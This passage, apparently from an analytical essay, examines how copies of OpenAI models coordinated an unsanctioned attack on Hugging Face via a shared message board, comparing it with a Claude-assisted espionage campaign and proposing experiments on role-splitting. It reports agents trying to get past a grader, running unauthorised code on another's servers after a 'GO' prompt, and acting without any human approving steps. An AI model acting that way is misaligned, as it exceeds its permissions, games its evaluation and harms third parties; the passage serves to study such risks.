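Losing its main coordinators did not permanently end the group's coordination. A large share of the agents stopped at once early on July 12, probably because something outside the group shut them down. By then, all 11 agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but by July 13 another agent had become an important coordinator. The drop in activity does not show how much the group depended on its leaders, because the group lost many ordinary workers at the same time and had found little of use at Hugging Face.

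All these accounts are based on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to do most of the reading. They caught the agents making mistakes, and they warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the group was. The messages are solid evidence that agents assigned work to one another, but explanations of why a particular agent did something are less reliable.

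### Where the direction came from

Both operations used general-purpose models for the steps. They differed in who directed those steps:

| Job | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | People and their software set the phases; Claude probably divided the work within them | Agents proposed lines of work and passed parts of them on |
| Carrying out each step | Copies of Claude, with common hacking tools | Copies of two OpenAI models |
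| Keeping track | The group's software and Claude's own records | Messages and files on the board |
| Recovering | Claude adapted to what it found; people checked the results and could change course | Whichever agents noticed a problem and took it on |

People still shaped the second case by launching the agents, setting them impossible tasks and giving some of them enough budget to run for days. But no person chose Hugging Face as a target or approved any step in the attack. The agents asked one another for the kind of permission that Claude's operators had given in 2025. One proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the group to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as deceptive, and the first dropped it.

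The agents took up the roles of recruiter and coordinator as the work went on, though nobody had trained them separately for these roles. OpenAI says it did train the research model for persistence and collaboration, among other things, and that this training included a tool for delegating tasks to a few sub-agents. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool had improvised ways to communicate, and training had reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from practice with the tool. The case suggests that developers can train coordination as a skill, as Imas and colleagues assumed in their economic model, but it does not show that a narrow model can learn it.

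### Two readings of the attack

On one reading, the attack shows that dangerous action divides into roles. It involved finding login details, finding a flaw, spreading through the network and assigning tasks, and different agents did much of this work. An attacker who knew the roles could train a small model for each one. The group would resemble the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues described, but with narrow members instead of broad ones.

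The other interpretation is that the agents could divide the work only because each of them could understand all of it. An agent could take over part of the work, drop it for something more useful, or notice that its assignment no longer made sense. If so, the roles describe what the agents were doing at the time but are weak evidence of what abilities they needed.

The agents' histories fit this second reading well. The agent that found the login details also found the first flaw in Hugging Face's systems, and an agent with apparently the same name vetoed the email. The first agent to run commands on the servers then became a coordinator. Searching the internet, exploiting software, judging a proposal and managing other agents are very different tasks, so a specialist in any one of them could not have done everything either agent did.

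Agents also changed jobs quickly, which supports the same conclusion. Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, over 90% took part in the attack, and most joined soon after the first flaw became known. An analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in information about the grader, while only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have joined because they saw how the attack might serve the common aim, not because another agent told them to. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, but the gap between 97 and 25 is large.

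The agents also appear to have used their messages more to share information than to give orders. The investigators counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, including replies and status updates, and only about 3,800 that were assignments, plans, holds and the like. The many requests to other agents were counted separately.

Other evidence counts against the second reading. The agents' understanding of the whole was wrong on the most important point, because the check they were trying to get past did not exist. Hundreds of them worked for days under this false assumption, much as copies of a model can agree on a wrong answer in a vote. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and hoped to find something interesting.

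Some agents contributed by following orders. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Similarly, the sub-agents in the espionage campaign worked without the wider context, while people and their software kept track of the whole operation. An agent evidently does not have to understand an operation to carry out a step in it, provided that somebody or something else does keep track of the whole.

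An agent's understanding of the whole operation can even be a disadvantage to the attacker. Some agents read the board, concluded that the attack was unethical and refused to join. A narrow model given only a list of passwords to test has less reason to refuse.

A third possibility is that the agents worked well together because they were similar. They often understood very short messages that would have baffled an outsider. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. Copies of a small specialist might share this advantage, but a set of different specialists would partly lose it.

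### Evidence that could separate the readings

An experiment on an isolated network could change one feature of the group at a time. It should include surprises, because under both readings the group would succeed if everything went to plan. For example, the records could be missing from the expected server, as they were at the dental firm, and the invoice that shows why could be in a folder that only the agent searching for passwords would open.

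| Change to the group | Expected result if roles are enough | Expected result if agents must understand the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Show each agent only its own assignment and the results it needs | Little loss | Agents fail to pass on things whose importance they can't see, such as the invoice |
| Let agents read everything but forbid them to change roles | Little loss | The group gets stuck when its original roles no longer fit the problem |
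| Replace the agents in one role with a specialist trained for it | Little loss in most roles | A large loss in most roles once something unexpected happens |
| Use general-purpose models from different developers | Little loss if they agree on a format | Little loss, because each model can still understand the whole |

The last change tests the effect of similarity among the agents. If it caused a large loss, the smooth cooperation on the board would have depended heavily on their common training, and neither reading would explain it fully. The experiment also needs a control group of unconnected agents with the same total budget, to show whether working together helped. A second control group could share results without assigning work, which would separate the board's value from that of the coordinators.

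Some evidence may already exist in a database the investigators built to sort the messages by topic. It holds about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, many of them linked to the agents that wrote and read them. That is more than the investigators counted on the board itself, partly because it includes duplicates and messages that agents failed to post. Someone with access to these data could find where a line of work stalled and trace what got it moving again. Specialists might have managed if the solution usually came from an agent in the same lane, using only what that lane had produced, but probably not if it usually came from an agent that had noticed something in another lane.

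Both readings could also be right. A group of generalists may be necessary to work out how to divide an attack into parts, but not to repeat it. OpenAI expects attackers to "refine and distill" such collectives and use them deliberately. Attackers could train small models on the transcripts of recruiters, coordinators and workers, then use them against a new victim. To test this, researchers would have to train specialists on records from one network and run them on another with obstacles that none of the original agents had met. They could then add general-purpose agents one at a time to see how many the group needs to find the invoice.
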